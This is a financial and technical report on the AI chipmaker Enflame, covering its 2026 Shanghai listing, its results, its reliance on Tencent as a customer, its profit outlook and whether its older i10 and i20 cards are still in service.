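Enflame's shares began trading in Shanghai on 11 September 2026. *Tencent-backed chipmaker Enflame nearly triples in its Shanghai debut* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised about 6.12 billion yuan at 142.18 yuan a share, and that the price closed at 397 yuan. That valued Enflame at about 171 billion yuan, more than 170 times its 2025 revenue. The new shares reduced Tencent's stake to 17.95 percent. Enflame plans to spend most of the money on its fifth and sixth generations of chips.

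Enflame's third-quarter revenue was 1.21 billion yuan, almost five times that of a year earlier and more than in all of 2025, according to *燧原科技第三季度营收同比增长近4倍，单季亏损持续收窄* (2026) from the financial site 东方财富网. The table gives amounts in millions of yuan.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 722 | 990 | 2,332 |
| Gross margin | 31% | 32% | 32% |
| Research and development | 1,312 | 1,135 | 989 |
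| Net loss | 1,510 | 1,164 | 754 |
| Tencent's share of revenue | 37.8% | 83.8% | Unconfirmed |

At the end of September, Enflame also held 6.4 billion yuan in customer prepayments, more than six times its 2025 revenue, which is strong evidence of demand for its current products. The customers are unnamed, but Tencent is the most likely source of most of the money. 金融界's *燧原科技：若经营不受不可抗力重大影响，预计2027年合并报表盈利* (2026) reports that, at a results briefing on 23 November, Enflame still expected Tencent's share of sales to remain high for some time. Enflame said it was actively pursuing work with other internet companies, model developers and telecom operators, but it announced no large order from any of them.

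In April, Enflame's central forecast was to roughly break even in 2026, slipping to 2027 if margins or deliveries disappointed. By November, it expected its first profit in 2027, as 第一财经's *燧原科技：预计在2027年可实现合并报表盈利* (2026) confirms. Rising material prices had pushed its margin below that of a year earlier. Enflame reported 7.43 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, which gives it time to wait for a profit.

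A new US rule limiting Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers may also affect what Tencent buys. In *小微日活3000万*, the commentator 卫夕指北 (2026) reports from Tencent's results call of 18 November that the rule would delay the next version of Hunyuan but was not affecting inference for the time being. Nearly all the Enflame cards at Tencent do inference, so any new business the rule creates for Enflame will probably be for the L600 and later training hardware.

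### Whether the i10 and i20 are still in use

Enflame no longer appears to sell many of either card. In April 2026, it expected that year's deliveries of cards and modules to come mainly from the third and fourth generations, and it compared only the S60 and L600 with competitors' current products. It may still sell a few older cards, perhaps from the stock it wrote down in 2023, to customers with traditional models.

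Some i20s may well still be running. A card bought in 2022 or 2023 would be three or four years old at the end of 2026, and an image classifier or speech model that ran well on it then would run just as well now. Enflame told the exchange that Tencent had used several successive generations of its products commercially at large scale, but did not say which remain in service. Software support is also uncertain, because Enflame doesn't specify in its descriptions of the latest TopsRider versions whether they still run on second-generation chips.
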